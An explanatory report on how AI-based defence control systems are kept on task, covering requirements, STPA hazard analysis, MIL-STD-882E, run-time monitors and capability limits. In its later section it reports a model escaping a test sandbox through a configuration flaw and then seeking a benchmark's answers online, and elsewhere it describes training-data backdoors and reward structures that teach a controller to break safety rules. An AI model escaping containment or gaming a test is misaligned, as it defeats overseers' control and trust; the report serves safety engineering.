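# How AI-based control systems in defence are kept on task: assurance methods and their limits

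## What AI-based control systems are and how they leave their task

In an AI-based control system, a learned component chooses, or strongly shapes, the actions of a vehicle, a weapon or an operation. Engineers train a learned component on examples instead of writing out its rules. Armed forces use such systems to fly jets, steer boats, pick out vehicles in drone video and draft plans for staff officers. Keeping a system on task means making sure that it does the job its users gave it, within the limits they set, even when a sensor fails, the weather worsens or someone tries to fool it. Engineers have worked on this problem since the first autopilots, more than a century ago, and much, but not all, of what they learned still applies.

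### The control loop

Sensors measure the situation, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and a motor or rudder carries it out. The situation changes, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each action becomes part of the next input.

An invented example is an uncrewed patrol boat that watches the approach to a harbour and reports the vessels it finds. A learned controller steers the boat using camera, radar and compass readings, and an operator on shore can take over by radio.

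Forget the learned part for a moment and give the boat a simple steering rule. It is off course by an angle e, and once a second the controller turns it back by some multiple K of that error. The error one second later is then:

e(t+1) = e(t) − K·e(t) = (1 − K)·e(t)

With K = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With K = 2.5, the boat overshoots, so an error of 10 degrees becomes −15, then 22.5. It swings wider every second, even though each command turns it towards the right heading. Somebody therefore has to check the whole loop, because checking the controller one decision at a time is not enough.

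US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by the human's role in that loop, according to CRS's *Defense Primer* (the Congressional Research Service's summary, updated in March 2026). With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the operator watches and can halt an engagement. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. US policy does not prohibit such weapons. The machine's technical sophistication does not affect its category, so an ordinary fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous.

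### What changes when a trained network decides

In the steering rule above, somebody chose the number K for a reason. If the boat swings too wide, an engineer can find the line of code, find the written requirement behind it, and fix whichever is wrong. Civil aviation relies on this link between code and requirements for its confidence in software. Under its standard, DO-178C, developers are asked to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. In one of the checks, called structural coverage, engineers run the tests derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code ran. Code that no test reached indicates a missing test or a function that nobody asked for.

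Try this on a neural network and it falls apart. The code is a long run of multiplications and additions, much the same for every input, so a handful of tests can exercise nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing. What separates a good network from a bad one is its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and no person chose those. A training program did, by search. Given N examples, each pairing an input x with a desired output y, it adjusts the weights θ to make this average small:

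(1/N) · Σ L( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

Here f_θ(x_i) is the network's output for example i, and the loss function L measures how bad that output is. Nobody writes an instruction such as "keep clear of swimmers" into the procedure. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation for the aerospace company Collins, states that, as a result, nothing in a learned component's source code traces to what its designers intended.

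It is unclear what else engineers could trace the requirement to. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) raises the question of whether a requirement that a car stop for pedestrians should be traced to particular parts of a network with hundreds of millions of weights, or to the million pictures of pedestrians used to train it. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) proposed several replacement links but conceded that the requirements for such jobs usually cannot be broken into low-level ones. Developers use a network for this job largely because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like.

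*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), says that training data partially and imprecisely expresses a system's requirements. A gap in the training data is therefore a gap in the requirements, and a compiler will not detect it.

The gaps between training examples are enormous. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of these images are meaningless static, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any training set. If the network did well on the examples and a new image resembles them, we can infer that it will probably do well again. This inference depends on how close the resemblance is, which Dstl warns can be hard to judge.

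*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) discusses a further problem. Established safety standards concentrate on malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a crashed processor, but a learned component can run exactly as its makers built it and still steer a boat into a pier.

### Testing, verification, validation and assurance

People mix up four terms that come up constantly in this work. Dstl draws useful distinctions between them, which the patrol boat can illustrate.

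A test checks one function and ends in a pass or a fail. For example, engineers drop a buoy in front of the boat and see whether the boat steers around it.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Suppose one requirement is that the boat stops when it loses radio contact. Engineers cut the link twenty times, and the boat stops each time. They conclude from these tests that it meets the requirement.

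Validation means checking that the written requirements describe what the users need. A harbour pilot who watches those same twenty trials may object that a boat lying dead in the ferry lane is a menace. The boat has then passed verification, and its specification has failed validation, on identical behaviour. (The guide has a road version: a stationary vehicle is safe in a parking space and may not be in the middle lane of a motorway.)

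Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as claimed. The harbourmaster wants this confidence before letting the boat out on Monday. Trial results and a record of what the training images covered are part of the evidence, but somebody still has to argue from them that this boat can work safely among ferries. Dstl adds that assurance guarantees nothing. It also wants the people gathering evidence to try to make the system misbehave, because a team with no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. How much assurance is enough depends partly on exposure, since a handful of boats out for a week can do less harm than thousands running for years.

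### The systems in use

Vehicles and aircraft are the most obvious AI-based control systems, but not all uncrewed craft are AI-based. The sea drones that Ukraine has used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, Reuters reported in August 2025, while the US Navy wanted boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. An American drone boat helped to rescue a fighter pilot whose jet went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to AP's *F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It was at least the second such rescue of the Iran war. A boat could do that job largely under remote control, so the rescues are better evidence that the boats are useful than that their software can operate unsupervised.

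The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Both competing designs have fired a missile, one in July and the other in November (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). Each shot was at a digital target in empty airspace, which made it a fair test of releasing a missile but a weak test of choosing what to shoot at. In June, the Air Force's stated goal was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September, the reported plan was for at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

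Target recognition systems are a second kind. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which began in 2017, runs computer-vision models over satellite and drone video and draws a yellow box round anything that looks like a target. An analyst then checks the label, so the control loop includes a person, but the software has influenced what that person looks at. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer, the Washington think tank CSIS credits the software platform built around these models with helping US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Many people were checking in parallel, so this figure does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. CSIS argues that the speed need not reduce rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, and settling the question would require a count of wrong labels.

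The third kind is the language model that advises staff, a general-purpose model that can do many tasks it was not specifically built for. Inside the Maven platform, these models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action. Far more people use them for office work. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal had more than 2 million users in a single week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, described how the Pentagon opened special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its whole workforce. This report does not count a model that tidies up a memo as a control system, but it does count one that strongly shapes an operation because tired staff accept its draft plan with light edits.

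How much of this is there? The best public figure for the United States comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, Pentagon officials put the number of AI uses reported across the department at 378 as of February. The unit is a "use case", meaning a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, and GAO gives the whole of Maven as an example of one. CSIS estimates that the Maven platform alone has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and the contractor's claim that the number doubles every six months. So 378 is a count of entries on a list, and says little about how many machines or people stand behind them. Nor is every entry a control system, since the department's definition of AI stretches from recognising patterns to taking action.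 (Those projects do not always follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines, as Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported.)

For comparison, the government-wide inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop. The difference in counts does not mean that the military uses a tenth as much AI, because the government-wide inventory includes pilot projects and retired uses, and because a small tool counts the same as a very large one.

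### Four ways of leaving the task

A system can leave its task because it controls badly, it pursues a badly stated objective, it meets conditions outside its operating envelope, or an enemy misleads it. The operating envelope is the stated conditions of place, speed, weather, traffic and task in which its users allow it to work.

Something as ordinary as a delayed sensor reading can cause bad control. With K = 1 in the earlier steering rule, the boat removes its whole error in one step. But if each compass reading arrives a second late, the controller corrects the error of a second ago, and the rule becomes e(t+1) = e(t) − e(t−1). If the boat has been steadily 10 degrees off course, its error then runs 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 and so on, so it zigzags forever.

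Failures on real boats have been more serious. Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. Much of the trouble seems to have been in the connections between systems, and nothing in that account suggests a badly trained network.

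A system with a badly stated objective does what its makers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. Dstl identifies the loss function as one common source of this problem. Mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign is much worse than most errors, but training will not account for that unless somebody builds it into the loss function. Suppose two networks each label 1,000 harbour images for the patrol boat. Network A makes 10 errors, all of them confusing one sort of buoy with another. Network B makes 8, but two of those are swimmers that it labels as open water. If every error carries a penalty of 1, A's average loss is 0.010 and B's is 0.008, so B is rated better. If only the penalty for a missed swimmer changes, to 100, B's average loss rises to 0.206 and A is rated much better.

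Cofer gives a demonstration of the third way. The Collins team, working in a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used a network that steered an aircraft by finding the centre line of a runway or taxiway in camera images. They trained it only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. In a second run, a separate monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The demonstration shows that a condition as ordinary as the time of day can take a system outside its envelope. It doesn't measure how often a carefully trained network would fail, because the team made this one poor on purpose.

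An enemy can deliberately cause failures that would otherwise be rare. A picture might confuse the boat only once in a million ordinary encounters, but an enemy who works out how to paint it on a hull can make it appear every time. Dstl's guide describes changes to an input that no human would notice but that flip the output. It also describes backdoors, which an attacker plants by altering a small part of the training data so that the network misbehaves only in chosen circumstances. Some attacks need no computing. For example, if a boat always gives way, a fishing vessel can force it out of the channel by sailing at it.

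Different methods address each of these.

| How the system leaves its task | Methods that address it most directly |
|---|---|
| It controls badly | Testing across many cases; formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set; a trusted backup controller; correcting faults that appear in service |
| It pursues a badly stated objective | Writing the task down and validating it with users; hard limits on what the system is able to do |
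| It meets conditions outside its envelope | Stating the envelope precisely; run-time monitors that notice departures and hand over to the backup |
| An enemy misleads it | Tests in which a team plays the enemy; protecting the training data; hard limits again |

The rows overlap. A proof that covers only morning light gives no assurance at four in the afternoon, and a monitor set to the wrong limit will enforce that limit. An enemy who jams the patrol boat's satellite positioning is deliberately pushing it outside its operating envelope. Whether the boat then drifts, stops or carries on into the ferry lane depends on choices its designers made long before.

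## Defining the task and the conditions for doing it

The patrol boat's designers start with a sentence, something like "watch the harbour approach and report the vessels you find". No trial can show that a boat has failed to do that, because people can argue forever about what counts as watching. The designers need statements that a recording of the boat's movements could prove false. Suppose they settle on four:

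1. The boat stays inside a boundary drawn on the chart.
2. It travels at no more than 15 metres per second (about 29 knots).
3. It keeps at least 200 metres from other vessels.
4. It returns to its berth if it loses the radio link.

For the first three, an engineer can check every moment t of a patrol against a formula:

p(t) ∈ B,  v(t) ≤ 15,  d_i(t) ≥ 200 for every other vessel i

Here p is the boat's position, B is the area inside the boundary, v is the boat's speed and d_i is its distance in metres from vessel i. The boat fails if it is recorded at 180 metres from any vessel, even for one second. The fourth requirement isn't ready yet, because radio links fade in and out. The designers still have to decide how long the boat can go without a valid message before the link counts as lost, say ten seconds, and how soon it must then turn for home.

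*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) does the same for a flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. It defines "join the formation" as staying within a set distance of an assigned point for at least a set time.

A requirement can have a number in it and still be wrong. Suppose the patrol boat can brake by 1 metre per second every second. From full speed it covers 15²/2 = 112.5 metres before it stops. If it is 250 metres from an anchored freighter and heading straight for it at full speed, it meets all four requirements, but braking alone will bring it to rest only 137.5 metres away. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trap for an aircraft that is still at a safe distance but closing too fast. The designers need a limit that depends on speed:

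d ≥ 200 + v²/2

The boat must then start braking 312.5 metres out at full speed, but only 212.5 metres out at 5 metres per second.

Keeping a 200-metre distance is harder with moving ships, because a ferry can come up behind the boat and no controller can guarantee its distance from a ship that someone else is steering. The designers might instead require that the boat never steers to within 200 metres of another vessel, and that it moves away when one closes in. They also have to rank the requirements, because returning home may mean passing close to the ferry.

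### The operating envelope in practice

Requirements like these hold only in certain conditions, which also have to be written down. Hobbs and colleagues limited their test to daylight, good visibility, a fixed altitude band and two aircraft in formation. No other traffic could be close by, except a plane taking photographs at a safe distance. They also assumed that nobody would try to interfere. If any condition failed, the human pilots would take over and end the test.

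That plan depends on the pilots or the ground crew noticing any departure from the expected conditions. The team assumed they would, which is reasonable with a safety pilot on board. The patrol boat has nobody on board, so if its envelope includes "waves under 1.5 metres" and "visibility over 2 kilometres", each condition needs a sensor and a threshold. Otherwise, the boat can leave its envelope without anything on board detecting it. It is hard to say what sensor would detect the absence of an enemy, and a military boat in service can't simply assume that there isn't one.

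Engineers don't always need to measure everything, though. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend defining regions of operation in which the whole system stays safe, then using a few external measurements to check that it remains within them. Nuclear engineers protect reactors this way, monitoring pressure, temperature and flow without a detailed model of the core. For the boat, speed, position and distance to the nearest vessel would provide much of the information needed, if the sensors are accurate.

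### Working back from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding requirements that a first list missed. It covers parts that interact badly and people who make poor decisions, as well as broken parts. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from a US defence information centre, recommends it for evaluating AI systems and sets out four steps.

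The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis by naming the unacceptable losses. For the patrol boat, these might be injury to a person, damage to a vessel, and a ship entering the harbour unreported. The analysts then list the hazards, which are states that could lead to those losses, and turn each hazard into a constraint. For example, "the boat is too close to another vessel" becomes "the boat shall keep its distance".

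The original four requirements do not cover the third loss. A boat tied up at an empty pier stays inside the boundary, never speeds and never approaches anyone, so it can meet all four without watching anything. The designers need a fifth requirement, for example that the boat reports 95% of vessels longer than 5 metres within two minutes of their entering the approach.

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The operator commands the boat's controller, the controller commands the engine and rudder, and sensor readings and reports flow back. In the third step, they ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts for this, which the boat's "return to berth" command can illustrate.

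| How the command goes wrong | What happens on the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The link is dead and the boat patrols on, with nobody able to stop it |
| It comes in the wrong situation | The boat turns for home across the bow of a ferry |
| It comes too early or too late | A one-second dropout sends the boat home and leaves the approach unwatched |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The link flickers back for a moment and the boat abandons its return |

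The fourth step is to work out how each of these could happen. The boat's radio might still detect a signal from shore and report a healthy link when the operator's commands are no longer getting through. The boat should therefore count valid messages and ignore the radio's status report. Or the operator's screen might have frozen on the last good picture, so that the operator thinks all is well. The screen should therefore show how old the picture is. Both requirements are new, and finding them did not involve imagining a broken part.

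### STPA on a neural network wingman

Hobbs and colleagues, led from the Air Force Research Laboratory, were the first to apply STPA to a neural network controller with run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component corrects any command from the network that would break a limit. Their planned test had three layers of protection: safety software to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a boundary, a separate monitor for quantities such as airspeed and roll, and a human safety pilot who could take over at any time.

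They identified five kinds of loss, including failure of the mission, and six hazards. When they examined the signals between the parts, they found that the design needed more feedback. For example, the crew needed to see the network's current plan and any faults, and to know which source of commands was controlling the aircraft.

The analysis also showed that the safety software might be unable to prevent a violation if the aircraft started the test too near the boundary or the other aircraft. The crew might have to enter a new boundary during the flight as conditions on the range changed, so the team added a check on the starting position. After some debate, they put it at the crew's interface so that the crew would learn of a bad boundary before it reached the safety software.

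Some of the rules were only preferences. For instance, the network should close at less than 10 feet per second between 100 and 300 feet from the lead aircraft. The team planned to train the network towards these rules without having the safety software enforce them. Another requirement was therefore to tell the safety pilot this, because the pilot might otherwise reasonably assume that the software would enforce them.

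The team still had to decide how much margin to leave between the safety software's limits and the monitor's, since too little would keep ending the test early. It also had to choose acceptable rates of missed and needless interventions, and to write contingency plans. Some of its requirements can't be checked yet, such as one that calls for "reasonable tolerance for small delays" in position updates without specifying how long a small delay is. The study is good evidence that STPA finds gaps in a design on paper, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more of them than another method would. It also doesn't show that the aircraft would have flown more safely, because the test was still hypothetical.

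### How control and severity set the amount of checking

Once developers have listed the hazards, they must decide how thoroughly to check the software behind each one. For US military systems, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard from 2012. For most hazards, engineers combine how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. For software, they replace the likelihood with the software's degree of control, on the grounds that nobody can estimate a single software function's chance of failure from historical data.

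*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a presentation on the then-new edition of the standard, describes the procedure. Engineers start from a hazard and determine how much control the software has over it. They combine this with the hazard's severity to get a "criticality index". The index runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5, and sets the minimum checking required.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
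|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can be relied on to catch an error in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: somebody or something else must complete the command, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: it informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
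| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Catastrophic" covers a death or a loss of at least $10 million, and "critical" includes injuries that could put three or more people in hospital. At index 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. A programme manager can decline to pay for the index 1 work, but must then prepare a formal assessment so that somebody with the authority can accept a "high" risk.

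The patrol boat could kill somebody in a dinghy, so the severity is catastrophic. With the learned controller alone, the boat falls into category 1 and gets index 1. Adding a backup controller that has time to act moves it to category 2, but the index is still 1. That seems sensible because a backup can fail too, but it leaves the developers analysing the code of a neural network, which reveals little, as the traceability problem showed. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) suggests a partial answer, which is to put bounds on the behaviour and show that anything inside them is safe, although that argument rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

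The categories also rely heavily on human oversight. Software that labels targets for an analyst might be placed in category 3 or 4 and checked less, because the analyst makes the decision. Kroll and Berzins cite a large literature showing that human supervisors of automation are often ineffective, because they come to depend on it, tire of its alarms or lose their own skills. If the analyst approves every label, the software has far more control in practice than its category implies.

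Green noted in 2023 slides that edition E of MIL-STD-882 had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. The revision has been slow. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) amended the edition without replacing it. It added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction that programmes include measures against it among their requirements (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*). A working group had by then found 62 gaps in the standard, but an edition F would follow only if the group recommended one and a standards council approved it (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites edition E, so the amended 2012 text appears to remain in force.

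### When the training objective contradicts the task

Even with good requirements, the developers can train the controller to break them by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions in simulation, collects points and shifts towards whatever earns more. Suppose the developers award the patrol boat 10 points for each minute that it tracks a vessel and deduct 5 for each minute that it spends within 200 metres of one. If its camera can hold a track only within 200 metres, the boat gains a net 5 points for each minute of tracking, so training rewards it for going too close.

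Keeping the separation rule: 0 − 0 = 0 points a minute

Breaking the separation rule: 10 − 5 = 5 points a minute

Over an hour, the controller that breaks the rule scores 300 and the one that follows it scores zero. Training therefore reinforces breaking the rule, and the designers see only a rising score.

No penalty can fix this problem, because the requirements contradict each other. If the designers raise the penalty to 11 points a minute, the boat loses a net point for every minute it tracks a vessel up close, so its best available score is zero, which it gets by tracking nothing. The designers need a better camera or a smaller separation distance.

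Suppose they buy a camera that holds a track all the time inside 200 metres and 40% of the time just outside. Tracking from the permitted distance now earns 4 points a minute, but close tracking still earns 5. With a penalty of 7, close tracking earns only 3, and the boat keeps its distance. In fog, the camera holds a track from outside only 20% of the time. The permitted distance then earns 2 points a minute, so a controller that has trained in fog will move in again. The penalty only lowers the score for breaking the rule, so in some weather breaking it still earns more than following it.

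Ending the training run at the first violation is a stronger deterrent. Hobbs and colleagues suggest this for the limits at which their aircraft's monitor hands control back to the pilot. A boat that expects to earn 4 points a minute for the next hour would lose 240 points if it broke a limit for a moment of better tracking. But this only shapes what the network learns, and a trained network can still make a mistake at sea.

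The best-known military example is probably the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a simulated air combat contest. Eight teams entered software pilots, and the winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Heron's software won its earlier rounds by flying straight at its opponent while firing its gun and veering off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). In training, human pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The rule prevents accidents and also makes sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

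The story holds up for Heron's software, though the Center did not describe the other finalists as fighting that way. It is less clear that the objective was badly stated, because neither DARPA nor the Center reported how Heron's engineers scored a near miss in training, and the contest evidently allowed the tactic. The software did what it had to do to win, but anyone who wanted a wingman that could train safely alongside people would have had to add the 500-foot rule to the task. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported DARPA officials saying during the broadcast that AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat. Live dogfight tests came later.

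### Requirements nobody thought of

All of these methods depend on what people put into them. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern civil aircraft has come from software failing to meet its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to flaws in the requirements, or in the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The developers had not dealt with the hazard of that one sensor failing. Aviation's record is less reassuring for learned controllers, because their builders find it hard to show that the software meets its requirements in the first place.

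Each fix can also introduce a new hazard, so the analysts have to repeat the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which protects an aircraft's electronics but can itself fail. The patrol boat's rule about returning home protects people from a boat that nobody can stop, but it also allows anyone who jams the radio for ten seconds to send the boat away and bring a ship in unseen.

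STPA's prompts help people notice such things, but the people doing the analysis still have to supply the losses and hazards. Hobbs and colleagues took three of their six hazards from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, adapted a fourth from an existing collision-avoidance system, and added two of their own about lost data and missed operations. They gathered other scenarios by interviewing people involved in the project. This is a sensible way to build a list, but no test can establish when the list is complete.

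A harbour pilot might quickly spot a gap in the patrol boat's list of requirements. The boat must keep 200 metres from other vessels, but a swimmer is not a vessel, so it could pass within a metre of one at full speed and still meet every requirement. Although "Somebody is hurt" was among the losses from the start, an analyst still has to think of swimmers before a requirement can cover them. The US standard partly allows for such gaps by having programme offices keep their hazard record open for the life of a system and add to it from accident reports and users' complaints.

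## Limiting what the system is able to do

A limit on what the boat is able to do can reduce the harm from hazards its designers never thought of, because it works even if nobody recognises them. A slower patrol boat would have given a swimmer some protection, even though nobody had listed swimmers as a hazard. At 5 metres per second, the boat hits with a ninth of the energy it has at 15 metres per second, and it can stop in 12.5 metres instead of 112.5.

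Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that control over an AI system depends either on limits set in advance or on a person who judges in real time what is allowed. A fuel injector pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so its engineers set the limits in advance. The patrol boat needs both, because its designers can't foresee every situation in the harbour and its operator can't always react in time.

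### The built-in limits compared

| Limit | What enforces it | Could the learned component alter it? | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on commands | A few lines of ordinary code, or a governor on the engine | Not if the cap runs on separate hardware | Speed and sharp turns, even in an emergency | Commands within the cap still add up to a collision |
| Boundary of place or time | Software that checks position and clock; a small fuel load | Not if the boundary software is separate | Usable water near the edge; patrol time | The position is false or the chart is wrong |
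| Physical weapon interlock | A gap in the firing circuit, or a mechanical stop | No | Time, and a person to close the switch | Somebody leaves the switch closed |
| Frozen weights | Read-only storage, with no training software on board | Not without a way to write to the storage | Learning from new conditions | Conditions change and the weights don't |
| Single-purpose model | The absence of other skills | Not without more training | Sometimes skill at the task itself | Unwanted skills survive in a cut-down model |
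| Restricted access to tools and data | Passwords, permissions and network connections | Possibly, if it can run code and finds a gap | Information and convenience | Somebody configures the restriction wrongly |
| Removal of training material | The absence of the knowledge | It can use the material if it can look it up | Sometimes neighbouring skills | The skill grows out of other training |

A cap on commands is the easiest to build. If the network calls for a turn of u degrees in the next second and the designers allow at most 15, the steering gear receives:

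u_out = max(−15, min(15, u))

Without the cap, the badly tuned steering rule with K = 2.5 swung the boat from 10 degrees off course to −15 and then 22.5. With the cap, the error runs 10, −5, 7.5, −7.5, 7.5 and so on, so the swings stop growing but the boat zigzags forever. The cap limits the harm a bad controller can do, but it doesn't fix the controller.

If the cap shares a processor and memory with the network, a fault in the network's software might disable it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual remedy, partitioning, in which engineers separate the critical parts from everything else and keep them as small and simple as they can. An engineer can check every line of a small limiter on its own chip, but nobody can check the network that thoroughly.

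Boundaries take up more room than the line on the chart suggests. Suppose the boat knows its position to within 10 metres and the boundary software takes a second to react. If the boat heads straight for the line at full speed, the software has to step in this far away:

10 + 15 + 112.5 = 137.5 metres

In a channel 1 kilometre wide, the boat can't head outwards at full speed in the strips along the two edges, which together take up 275 metres, more than a quarter of the width. The boundary also works only if the boat's position is calculated correctly. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could lead the boat over the line while its software calculates that it is in mid-channel. Sending the boat out with a nearly empty tank is a much cruder way to set a boundary, but it limits how far the boat can go whatever its software calculates.

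If a navy mounted a gun on the boat, an interlock could be a switch in the firing circuit that somebody has to close by hand before the boat leaves. While the switch is open, no output from the network can fire the gun, because the current has no path. Once the switch is closed, it has no effect on what the gun shoots at. Warships have long had a related device, a cut-out that keeps their guns from hitting their own superstructure. But a cut-out is fixed to the ship, so on the patrol boat it would protect the mast but not the pier. To protect the pier, the designers would need the boat's position and heading, and would have to rely on software again.

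Freezing a network's weights keeps the trial evidence valid, because the network that goes to sea is the same one that was tested. The drawback is that it repeats its mistakes. If glare off a newly painted ferry makes the network misread the camera image, it will make the same error every sunny day until somebody retrains it. An enemy who finds a trick that works on one boat can also use it against the rest of the fleet.

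In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argue that a system could safely keep learning in service if an independent safety function surrounds it. The function treats the AI as a black box, so changes inside the AI don't matter. This seems right about safety but less so about the task. A boat meant to report ships could learn to loiter in an empty corner of the harbour, where it would report none and never trigger the safety function.

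### Narrow models and narrow access

A steering network trained only on harbours can't write malicious software. However, developers may not be able to limit every military system this way. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found that whether a system can be trained on one job and nothing else depends on the job.

Researchers gave small networks a string of zeros and ones and trained them to work out whether the number of ones in 16 particular places was odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. When the researchers added four easier versions, each covering 4 of the 16 places, 27 of the 40 learned the full task. The networks probably learned the small tasks first and then combined the answers. The researchers call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train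 on a broad range of text. A narrow network is therefore probably fine for steering a boat, but less promising for a planning assistant, which has to understand orders written in ordinary language.

Developers can also prune a broad model, removing the parts that contribute least to the wanted skill. In some of the small networks, however, the wanted and unwanted skills were entangled. Even after the team pruned as much as the wanted skill allowed, a little retraining brought back part of the unwanted one. An extra round of training that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero before pruning could fix this, at least in networks of that size.

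If the job needs a broad model, engineers can limit what it can reach. For example, a planning assistant might read the harbour chart and draft a patrol plan but have no password for the system that sends orders to the boat. (A supplier's contract can rule out uses as well, but a contract restrains the customer and has no hold on the software.)

Access restrictions work only if somebody sets them up correctly, and a model that can run code may find a mistake. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a closed environment during cybersecurity tests in the UK by exploiting a configuration flaw, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). It then looked for a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A network that only outputs a rudder angle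 could not have done this, so access restrictions are least reliable for the models that most need them.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also remove a subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with text related to biological weapons. The team searched the training documents for suspicious terms and, in the stricter version, removed every document that contained at least two, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

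The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on unrelated subjects. The team then retrained them on the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training.

But when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Filtering therefore does little good unless developers also restrict the model's ability to search for the removed material. The researchers see this as an advantage for suppliers that keep control of their models, because they could connect a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. An army, for example, might give only its bomb-disposal teams access to that database.

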